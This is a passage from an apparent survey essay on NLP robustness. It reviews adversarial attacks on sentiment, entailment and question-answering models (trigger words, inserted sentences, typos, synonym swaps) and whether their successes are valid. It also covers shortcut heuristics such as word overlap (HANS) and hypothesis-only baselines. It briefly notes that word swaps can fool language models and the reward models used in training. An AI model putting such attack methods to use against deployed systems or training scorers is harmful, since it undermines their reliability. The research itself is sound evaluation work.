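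These numbers don't support ranking the three tasks, with entailment as the weakest, because they measure different things. Any wrong label counts as an error in sentiment and entailment, but an attack on question answering succeeds only if BiDAF outputs the exact false answer, so any other wrong span does not count.

The rules for choosing triggers also differed between tasks. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the triggers for sentiment analysis, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review might make it more positive. They allowed negation words in the SNLI triggers, and "nobody", "never", "nothing" and "none" were among the most effective. "Nobody a dog is outdoors" is ungrammatical, but a reader trying to make sense of it may well take it as a denial, which would make contradiction a reasonable label.

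This cannot explain the whole result. The word "championship" lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.8%, even though it does not express denial. Wallace and colleagues found instead that the trigger words were strongly associated with particular labels in the training data.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later work with a similar title, points out that simple checks can detect such ungrammatical strings. It therefore describes a search for natural-sounding triggers, but its experiments cover only sentiment.

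### Adding a sentence or a phrase

An attacker can also leave the original words alone and add new ones. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2020) does this to Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and to SQuAD passages. The program encodes an ordinary sentence as a vector, then uses the gradient to change the vector as little as possible until the decoded sentence causes the chosen error. In a review, the starting sentence comes from the review, and the new one goes at the front. In a SQuAD passage, the starting sentence is the question rewritten as a statement with a false answer, and the new one goes at the end.

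One question asks who ended a television series in 1989, and the passage names Jonathan Powell. The attack program changed the sentence "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" to "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". The system's answer changed to Donald Trump, although the new sentence gives a different year and does not mention the series.

On Yelp, the attack pushed BERT's rating to the opposite end of the five-star scale in 99.0% of cases. On SQuAD, it made BERT give the chosen false answer in 43.4% of cases, and BERT's F1 fell from 88.6% to 47.3%. Forcing one exact answer is the harder goal, because a passage has thousands of possible spans while a review has only five possible ratings. The gap in success rates therefore doesn't by itself show that classification is much weaker than question answering.

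The risk that an added sentence will change the correct answer differs by task. In question answering, a sentence about someone else doesn't change who ended the series. In review classification, a fair reader infers the rating from the whole review, so a new sentence may shift it.

*AdvExpander* (2020) describes an attack that adds phrases within sentences, such as "in the neighborhood" after "most people". It covers SNLI, IMDB reviews and Quora question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. To keep an entailment pair's label correct, the attack inserts a phrase only where both texts share the expression it modifies, and inserts the same phrase in both. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "Two dogs are outdoors". The first sentence still entails the second if "with red collars" is added after "Two dogs" in both, but not if it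 is added only in the second.

The program may add a phrase to just one text of a neutral or contradictory pair, which is less safe because the phrase can change the correct label. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the sentence about the running dogs only if the pets are the same dogs. If the hypothesis becomes "The pets in the house next door are sitting on a couch", many readers would label the pair neutral.

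BERT's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 27.2% on SNLI and from 92.0% to 16.4% on IMDB. The 27.2% includes examples that the program left unchanged because every possible insertion would have broken their grammar. Without those examples, accuracy on SNLI is 6.2%, so which task appears harder to attack depends on whether they are counted.

### Typing errors and rewriting rules

A typo rarely changes what a sentence means, so typos should allow a cleaner comparison of the three tasks. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) used the gradient to find the word that most influenced BERT's prediction, then tried likely typos in that word, such as a missing letter or a letter from a neighbouring key. They repeated the test with the least influential word and with a random one. In SQuAD, the typo was always in the question.

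| Word with the typing error | Sentiment accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.9% | 88.2% |
| least influential | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| random | 86.1% | 60.5% |
| most influential | 69.0% | 45.9% |

A single typo in the least influential word lowered BERT's score by about one point in sentiment analysis but by more than 20 points in question answering, probably because a question is short and most of its words help to locate the answer. BERT also splits unfamiliar words into fragments, so "inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd", which have little to do with "inspire".

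For the most influential word, exact match on SQuAD fell from 80.4% to 23.6%, further than F1 did, so many of the new answers must have shared words with the correct one. F1 gives such answers partial credit, whereas sentiment accuracy counts each prediction as either right or wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested whether people notice the typing errors, but not whether they can still answer the questions. Ten people had three seconds per sentence, and they spotted a single error in the most influential word in only about 16 of 100 sentences, which suggests that such errors are easy to overlook. But hitting a neighboring key can also change 1880 to 1890, so that the question asks about a different year.

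In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin translated sentences into another language and back to get paraphrases, then turned these into general rewriting rules, as Jin and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier attacks. A rule might replace "What is" with "What's". Human judges rated the resulting examples as better than those written by people. A person can also check a rule once instead of checking every example it produces. But Wallace and colleagues point out that a rule works only on texts that contain the wording it rewrites, whereas a trigger can be placed in front of any text.

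### How many of the successes are valid?

Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". The attack by Alzantot and colleagues scored 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the edited review as negative, arguably correctly.

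They then tightened the limits. A replacement now needed a cosine of at least 0.9 to the original word, the two texts needed a similarity of at least 0.98, and the edit could not introduce a grammatical error. The success rates against BERT collapsed:

| Limits | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| strict | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

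The strict limits also changed which task was easier to attack. Both entailment datasets were easier to attack than any of the review datasets under the original limits, but SNLI was harder to attack than IMDB or MR under the strict ones.

Removing the word limit had the largest effect, raising the success rate on SNLI from 7.2% back to 69.8%. Switching to the search method of Alzantot and colleagues only raised the rate on MR from 10.6% to 12.0%. The success rate of a synonym attack therefore depends mainly on which edits the attacker permits.

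Raters now agreed that the edits to reviews preserved the meaning, with average scores of 3.94 to 4.18. But Morris and colleagues did not have people rate the entailment pairs. They based the limits on what readers accept in reviews, and those limits may be too loose for entailment.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check examples from both kinds of task. They built the AdvGLUE test set by running many attacks on five tasks and filtering the results. They report in summary that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled people as well. Their detailed figures are less severe, because automatic filters removed most of the examples before anyone read them. The filters kept only examples that fooled three different models and, for word-level attacks, changed no more than 15% of the words, but they didn't check whether the labels were correct.

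Five people then labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed and the majority chose the original label. The following shares, calculated from the average filter rates of five word-level attacks, cover only the examples that people saw:

| Task | Rejected by people | Rejected because people agreed on a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 53% | 18% |
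| Entailment (MNLI) | 71% | 26% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 58% | 26% |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 70% | 18% |
| Do these questions mean the same? (QQP) | 68% | 31% |

Human judges rejected a larger share of examples in every two-text task than in sentiment. Part of the difference reflects ordinary disagreement, since individual annotators matched the official label on unaltered examples 89% of the time in sentiment and 80% on MNLI. All the rejected shares are probably higher than they would be for attacks in general, because an example whose correct label has changed is more likely to fool three models at once and so reach the judges.

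The kind of edit mattered even more than the task. Judges rejected 63% of TextFooler's examples on sentiment analysis and 78% on MNLI. For TextBugger, which mostly introduces typing errors, they rejected 22% on sentiment analysis and 35% on MNLI.

People's own scores on altered examples give another measure of validity. *AdvExpander* and the T3 study both report them:

| Attack | Task | Human score before | Human score after |
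|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB reviews | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| TextFooler | Quora question pairs | 85.0% | 71.5% |
| AdvExpander | IMDB reviews | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| AdvExpander | Quora question pairs | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| T3 (word version) | Yelp reviews | 95% | 82% |
| T3 (word version) | SQuAD | 91.0% | 82.9% |

Swapping words reduced human accuracy more when people had two texts to compare, while adding a sentence reduced it more in reviews than in question answering, so no task is the safest for every attack. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also reports that most attacks on sentiment classifiers succeed but often produce unnatural text and fail to preserve the original label.

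The correction is simple in principle. If s is the measured success rate and v is the share of successful examples that are valid, then

valid success rate = s × v

Researchers in fact verification, where a system checks a claim against evidence, use a score like this. They count an error in the attacker's favour only if the altered claim has the correct label.

TextFooler succeeded on about 96% of short reviews against one network and about 96% of SNLI pairs against BERT. If v is the agreement that Jin and colleagues measured, 92% for reviews and 85% for SNLI, the valid success rates are about 88% and 81%. If v is instead the share of TextFooler's examples that the AdvGLUE judges accepted, 37% in sentiment and 22% on MNLI, the rates are about 36% and 21%. The second pair is only a rough guide, because v comes from other datasets and stricter judges. Either way, the apparent tie becomes a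 clear difference, so success rates on two tasks can be compared only if someone has measured validity on each.

Models still make many errors on examples that pass such checks. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder that played no part in selecting the AdvGLUE examples, scored 96.3% on ordinary sentiment examples and 57.9% on AdvGLUE's. On MNLI it fell from 91.0% to 58.4%. The losses are similar, although TextFooler results alone would have suggested that models were more vulnerable on entailment. Some doubtful examples also pass the checks. In one, "influenced" became "infected", so the question asks which strangers have "infected your life the most". A model is marked wrong if it no longer labels this question as equivalent to one about influence.

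### Similar attacks on language models

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, ran the older attacks on three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and changed only the question or the instruction. MMLU questions come without a passage, so they test knowledge more than reading comprehension.

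Replacing words lowered accuracy moderately, and introducing typos lowered it less. Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude that modern language models cope much better with typos than with word changes. If so, the weakness that Sun and colleagues found in BERT has largely faded. But Dubrovsky and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing a word can subtly alter a question's meaning, so word changes may have lowered accuracy more partly because they changed some of the correct answers. Both attacks also tended to reduce accuracy about equally across all three models, as one would expect if the questions had become harder or unclear.

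In other recent work, language models write the altered text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that such text fools GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four classification tasks and also works on models the attacker did not target. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) shows that word swaps and inserted text can fool search systems, generative language models, and the reward models that score answers during training. Swaps chosen by gradient tend to produce nonsense, but swaps suggested by a masked language model, which fills in missing words as BERT does, are much more readable and still succeed.

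These results show that language models are still vulnerable to attack. None of the results compares the three tasks under the same attack with validity measured for each, so they don't establish whether entailment or question answering is more fragile than classification.

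## Do entailment systems mistake shared words for entailment?

An entailment system could score well without reading closely if it simply checked how many words the two texts share. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", although only one of the hypothesis's four words occurs in it. The same premise contradicts "Two cats are running through a field", although it contains six of those seven words. Lexical overlap, as most of this work measures it, is that share:

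overlap = (hypothesis words that also occur in the premise) / (all hypothesis words)

The word overlap is 25% for the first pair and 86% for the second. A system that relied on overlap would predict entailment for high-overlap pairs that lack it and miss real entailments in low-overlap pairs. To test for this fault, researchers built challenge sets in which they controlled the overlap.

### Changing one word

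In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made each hypothesis by replacing one word or a short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training data. Changing a man holding a saxophone to a man holding an electric guitar produces a contradiction, while changing a very sad girl to a very unhappy one produces an entailment. Changing a couple drinking wine to a couple drinking champagne produces a neutral pair, because the wine may or may not be champagne.

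Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so no model faced an unfamiliar word. A filter removed replacements that produced a rare pair of neighbouring words, such as "Michael Syria" for "Michael Jordan". Three people then judged each pair. The finished set has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and only 47 are neutral. Glockner and colleagues put human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. The models they trained on SNLI found the new pairs much harder:

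| Model | SNLI test set | One-word test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 |

Decomposable Attention matches each word with similar words in the other text and ignores word order. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each text into a vector separately, without comparing individual words. KIM is ESIM with added information from WordNet. For each pair of words that the attention mechanism lines up, KIM also receives a code for their relation, such as being opposites. This knowledge adds less than a point on the ordinary SNLI test but 18 points on the new test.

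Glockner and colleagues also wrote a simple program that looks up the two differing words in WordNet and ignores the rest of the sentence. It scored 85.8% on the new test, higher than any of the neural models. A high score therefore shows that a system can identify how two words are related, but not that it uses the rest of the sentence.

The results differ widely between categories of words:

| Category | Example | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM |
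|---|---|---|---|---|
| colours | red, blue | 85.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| numbers | five, seven | 53.5% | 75.5% | 93.4% |
| antonyms | loves, dislikes | 41.6% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
| countries | Mexico, Peru | 15.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% |
| ordinals | fifth, 16th | 2.1% | 21.0% | 56.6% |
| planets | Mars, Venus | 31.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| synonyms | happy, joyful | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

Only the synonym category contains entailments. The other categories, which also include nationalities, drinks, rooms, materials, vegetables and musical instruments, are mainly contradictions. Decomposable Attention and ESIM did better on synonyms than the WordNet program, which scored 70.5%. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models got these right because the sentences looked alike, rather than by recognising the synonyms.

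But a plain overlap rule would fail on every kind of contradiction, since the overlap is high in all of them. ESIM got 96% of the colour examples right and 3% of the planet examples. Its accuracy depended on how many contradictions in the training data had the original word in the premise and the replacement in the hypothesis. It was 40.2% with no such examples, 91.4% with five to nine, and 98.5% with a hundred or more. ESIM seems to have relied on overlap when it had not learned that two words exclude each other.

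These errors were more common when the two words had similar vectors. Decomposable Attention, which keeps its word vectors fixed during training, got 46.2% of contradictions right when the words' cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when it was above 0.9.

Training on more text improved accuracy. Adding MNLI to ESIM's training data raised its score from 65.6% to 74.9%, and fine-tuned encoders, which are pretrained on far more text, nearly solve the test. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports 92.2% for the smaller version of BERT, well above KIM, even though BERT was not given a dictionary.

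### Adding a phrase that is always true

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 mistakes made by a strong MNLI model and attributed 29 to word overlap. In some, the model predicted entailment because the premise and hypothesis shared many words, and in others it predicted neutral because they shared few.

To test the effect of low overlap, they needed to add words without changing the label. Their solution comes from logic. If T is a statement that is true in every situation, then

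if p entails h, p also entails (h and T)

Contradictory and neutral pairs also keep their labels, so Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, which consists of labelled pairs held back from training. They call this the word overlap test, although it lowers the overlap. The negation test instead adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. A third version adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.

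The sentences are odd, but people could still label them. Annotators agreed with the original labels for 91% of the pairs with an altered hypothesis and 85% of those with a lengthened premise. These rates are similar to the usual agreement on MNLI.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the tests on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another fine-tuned encoder. The first two rows of this table are recurrent networks from the original study, which read a text word by word in both directions:

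| Model | Unaltered | Hypothesis + "and true is true" | Hypothesis + "and false is not true" | Premise + "and true is true" five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% |

Naik and colleagues conclude that their models treat shared words as a strong sign of entailment and otherwise default to neutral. The BiLSTM's errors fit this conclusion, as false neutral predictions made up 39% of its errors on unaltered pairs and 83% after "and true is true" was added. Adding the phrase with "not" also mainly increased false neutral predictions, although a model that had linked "not" with contradiction should have wrongly predicted contradiction instead. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) also describes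 a bias towards predicting non-entailment when overlap is low, which most work on overlap had neglected.

Low overlap explains the newer encoders' errors less well. Suppose the hypothesis is "Two dogs are running" and the premise contains all four words. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis once lowers the overlap from 100% to 50%, and adding it five times lowers it to 17%. If low overlap caused the errors, more repetition should produce more of them. But when Aspillaga and colleagues tried this on XLNet, its accuracy fell by about 20% after one copy and then rose with each further copy, almost to its original level. RoBERTa's errors don't fit the explanation well either, because most were neutral pairs that it labelled as entailment, even though the added words had made the two texts less alike.

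The lengthened premise raises a similar doubt about the recurrent networks. Adding words to the premise cannot reduce the share of hypothesis words found there, but it greatly worsened these networks' performance. The tests clearly show that irrelevant text can cause systems to make errors, but they are weaker evidence that word overlap is the reason.

Naik and colleagues also tried to fix this fault by adding a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached. The retrained BiLSTM scored 68.9% on that phrase but only 49.0% when the phrase was "and green is not red", so it had learned to ignore the specific phrase rather than obviously true statements in general. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, closed the gap on both the word overlap and negation tests with a small number of examples, but that may reflect the same narrow learning.

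Another of Naik and colleagues' tests increases the word overlap instead. It pairs an MNLI sentence with a copy that replaces one word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Their six models scored between 6% and 36%, when guessing would give 33%, and about 86% of the errors were false predictions of entailment. This is better evidence for an overlap rule, though the test again depends on the models knowing particular words.

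### Keeping the words and changing their order

Rearranging a sentence avoids the need for such knowledge, because it can change how the words relate without changing the words themselves. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) made two versions of SNLI hypotheses such as "A woman is using a large umbrella". "A large umbrella is being used by a woman" keeps the meaning, while "A woman is being used by a large umbrella" reverses the roles, so the label becomes contradiction. They left out verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", because reversing the roles usually doesn't change the meaning.

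ESIM got 80.8% of the harmless versions right but only 1.4% of the reversals. Decomposable Attention scored 83.0% and 1.1%, and a third model, pretrained on ordinary text, scored 84.3% and 5.4%. After training with such examples, ESIM and the pretrained model got more than 98% of the reversals right. Decomposable Attention reached only 50.4%, because it ignores word order and so cannot tell who is using whom.

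Many reversals are absurd, however, so a retrained model can reject them without looking at the premise. Kim and colleagues therefore also swapped people's names in claims based on Wikipedia. For example, Lois Lane's name came from Lola Lane's, but the reverse also sounds plausible. No model got more than 4.4% of these name swaps right before retraining. The best reached 75.4% afterwards, on a test of just 69 examples.

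McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a much larger set on this principle, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It tests for three faulty rules:

| Heuristic | The faulty rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
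| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules are nested. "The artist slept" is a complete clause in its premise, so it is also an unbroken run of words, all of which occur in the premise. "The actor danced" is an unbroken run but not a grammatical unit, because the subject of "danced" is the doctor. To keep the tests separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no example for a broader rule also fit a narrower one.

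A program generated the sentences from templates. One template, "The N₁ P the N₂ V" (N for noun, P for preposition, V for verb), produces "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Each heuristic is right on five templates and wrong on five others. Each of the 30 templates produced 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

The sentences avoid the problem with the umbrella because nearly all their nouns refer to people, such as doctors, judges and tourists, who can plausibly do or undergo any of the actions described. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the test requires. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if its training data only contained "believed"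 with a noun as its object.

They trained four models on MNLI, including SPINN, which combines words according to the grammatical structure of the sentence. The columns under "follows" cover pairs for which the heuristic gives the correct answer, and the others cover pairs for which it fails:

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, follows | Subsequence, follows | Constituent, follows | Overlap, does not follow | Subsequence, does not follow | Constituent, does not follow |
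|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Random guessing would have scored 50% in each HANS column, so most of the scores on the right, which are under 10%, reflect a consistent error.

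BERT's accuracy varied by template. It got 39% right on conjunctions, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In a sentence with "if", neither clause has to be true. BERT got about half of these right when the hypothesis was the clause after "if", but none when it was the other clause.

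The 0% comes from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. On conjunctions, they ranged from 12% to 72%. The copies failed more consistently on the other two heuristics, where none got more than 14% of the false subsequences or 24% of the false constituents right.

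### Why a system would learn the rule

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the models learned the heuristics because they work on MNLI. They counted the training examples to which each one applies:

| Heuristic | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

When every word of a hypothesis occurs in the premise, the label is entailment 89% of the time. The heuristic of always predicting entailment in such cases fails on only 261 of about 393,000 training examples, so a model would gain little by learning the correct rule. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, without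 learning anything about word order.

The imbalance probably arose from how people wrote the data. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest that workers asked to write an entailed sentence saved effort by reusing words from the premise.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) gives a higher count of the counterexamples in MNLI, 727 non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Removing the non-entailed pairs with high overlap from the training data did much more harm than removing pairs at random, and left most pretrained models close to guessing. The models' ability to handle such cases therefore seems to have depended on a tiny part of MNLI.

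Another possible explanation is that BERT lacks the necessary grammar, although it does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to tell subjects from objects. Min and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. If BERT represents the grammar but has not learned to use it for entailment, training on a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others too. If it lacks the grammar, it will need many examples of each construction.

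Swapping the subject and object of an MNLI hypothesis gives a new training pair, with the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" is paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled neutral. Adding 1,215 such pairs to BERT's training data raised its average accuracy on the non-entailed overlap cases in HANS from 28% to 73%, without lowering its score on MNLI. With only 405 pairs, BERT correctly classified every HANS case with a swapped subject and object.

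Accuracy improved on other constructions as well. If a judge standing behind a manager saw some doctors, it does not follow that the doctors saw the manager, and accuracy on pairs of this kind rose from 41% to 89%. Adding sentences with their words in random order did not help, which suggests that BERT had not just learned to predict non-entailment more often when overlap was high. But accuracy on passives rose only from about 1% to 13%. Most of the failure on lexical overlap therefore seems to come from the training data, while the failure on passives may reflect a gap in what BERT learned from ordinary text.

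### Does retraining teach the grammar or the templates?

McCoy and colleagues had already retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. BERT and ESIM then scored almost 100% on all parts of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap cases right, as expected, since it ignores word order. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

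A model could achieve this by memorising 30 templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing the models on those. These are some of BERT's results:

| Premise and hypothesis in the omitted template | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | With the other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
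| Probably the artists saw the authors. / The artists saw the authors. | non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | entailment | 100% | 0% |
| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. / The judges saw the athlete. | entailment | 98% | 20% |
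| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | entailment | 100% | 3% |

BERT improved in the first two rows, but in the last three it now rejected many hypotheses that do follow. The two rows on passives come from different training runs. When the training data included only passives whose hypothesis follows, BERT accepted every hypothesis after a passive premise. When it included only passives whose hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT rejected them all. In each run it had learned which label goes with passives instead of how to work out who did what to whom. Some of the gains on non-entailed pairs may likewise come from a new tendency to answer "non-entailment".

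Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, found similar limits with other constructions. They trained BERT to recognize that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same, and that a number above 7 is also above 2. BERT had trouble with the first when sentences were more complex than those in training, and with the second when the numbers came from a different range. The researchers warn that success after retraining may show only that a model has learned the form of one dataset.

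Training with HANS-like pairs also helped somewhat on examples unlike those in HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on an existing set of comparisons, which HANS does not contain. In one example, the premise says that a cat is not nastier than a dog and the hypothesis says that the dog is not nastier than the cat. The training raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on the entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, so BERT was not just rejecting entailment more often on this set. McCoy and colleagues think accuracy improved more on the short comparisons because most HANS sentences are short.

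### How much does HANS prove?

HANS is hard for people too. The 95 crowdworkers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept got 76% right, while crowdworkers in another study scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97% on HANS. Some of the HANS sentences mislead readers partway through. In an earlier experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

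Difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' results, however. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while BERT was right on 95% to 99% of entailed pairs and 4% to 16% of non-entailed ones. People who judged by shared words would have shown the same imbalance as BERT.

HANS also merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment. "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, but a reader may take it to imply that he didn't. Merging the labels avoids that dispute. It also makes the test easier for models, since either label counts as correct for a non-entailed pair. A model that chose among the three MNLI labels at random would get 67% of these pairs right. McCoy and colleagues also trained models on MNLI with the two labels merged, and the results were much the same.

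A more serious problem is that the HANS sentences are strange. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares non-entailed pairs from HANS with non-entailed pairs from MNLI in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. Models fine-tuned on MNLI got 56.2% of the HANS pairs right and 93.6% of the MNLI pairs. The models therefore do not predict entailment whenever overlap is high, but the comparison doesn't show that they ignore overlap. An MNLI pair can contain a new word or a negation that indicates the label, while the sentences in a HANS pair often differ only in grammar. Models seem to rely on overlap mainly when they find no other cue that they have learned to use.

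Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a challenge set is fair only if the training data give a model enough evidence to learn what the set requires. By McCoy and colleagues' own count, MNLI offers little evidence against the overlap rule. The low scores are therefore a poor measure of what a type of model could learn, but they still show what these models did learn from a standard dataset.

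Finally, 30,000 pairs from 30 templates are not 30,000 independent tests. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a model's accuracy over repeated training runs into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [Σ Var(cᵢ) + Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

N is the number of examples, cᵢ is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 if not, and the second sum covers all pairs of different examples. If the answers to two examples tend to change together, their covariance is positive and the score becomes less stable. On HANS the second sum contributes most of the variance, because the model's answers to sentences from the same template tend to change together. After adjusting for dataset size, BERT's score varied about 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI.

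Zhou and colleagues also ran all three kinds of test on the same models, trained on SNLI and MNLI together, and averaged the scores over ten training runs. On Glockner and colleagues' one-word replacements, ESIM scored 78.5% and BERT 95.5%. With "and true is true" added to the hypothesis, they scored 58.0% and 59.6%. On HANS as a whole, where always answering "entailment" gives 50%, they scored 49.9% and 62.3%. Pretraining removed most of the errors about related words but left most of those about grammar and empty phrases. This uneven improvement suggests that the three sets don't all measure a single habit of matching words.

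## How much can a system get right from half of its input?

A system that uses the lexical overlap heuristic still has to compare the two texts, but a cruder shortcut is to ignore one of them. An entailment system can guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and a question answering system can pick a likely-looking span without reading the question. A sentiment classifier cannot take this shortcut because it has only one text. Researchers test for it by withholding one text, or many of the words in both, and counting how many answers the system still gets right.

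In these tests, a score that stays high is a bad sign, because a human often can't work out the answer from half of the input. An attack leaves the correct answer clear to a human, so a falling score is the bad sign there.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses and 53.9% of MNLI's, compared with about 35% from always choosing the most common label.

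Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar hypothesis-only baseline, a recurrent network, on ten datasets. It clearly beat the commonest label on six of them. The last column below gives the best score that any system had reached with both texts at the time:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | Both texts |
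|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote one for each label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | people wrote one for each label | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SICK | rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| SPR | a program filled in templates | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |

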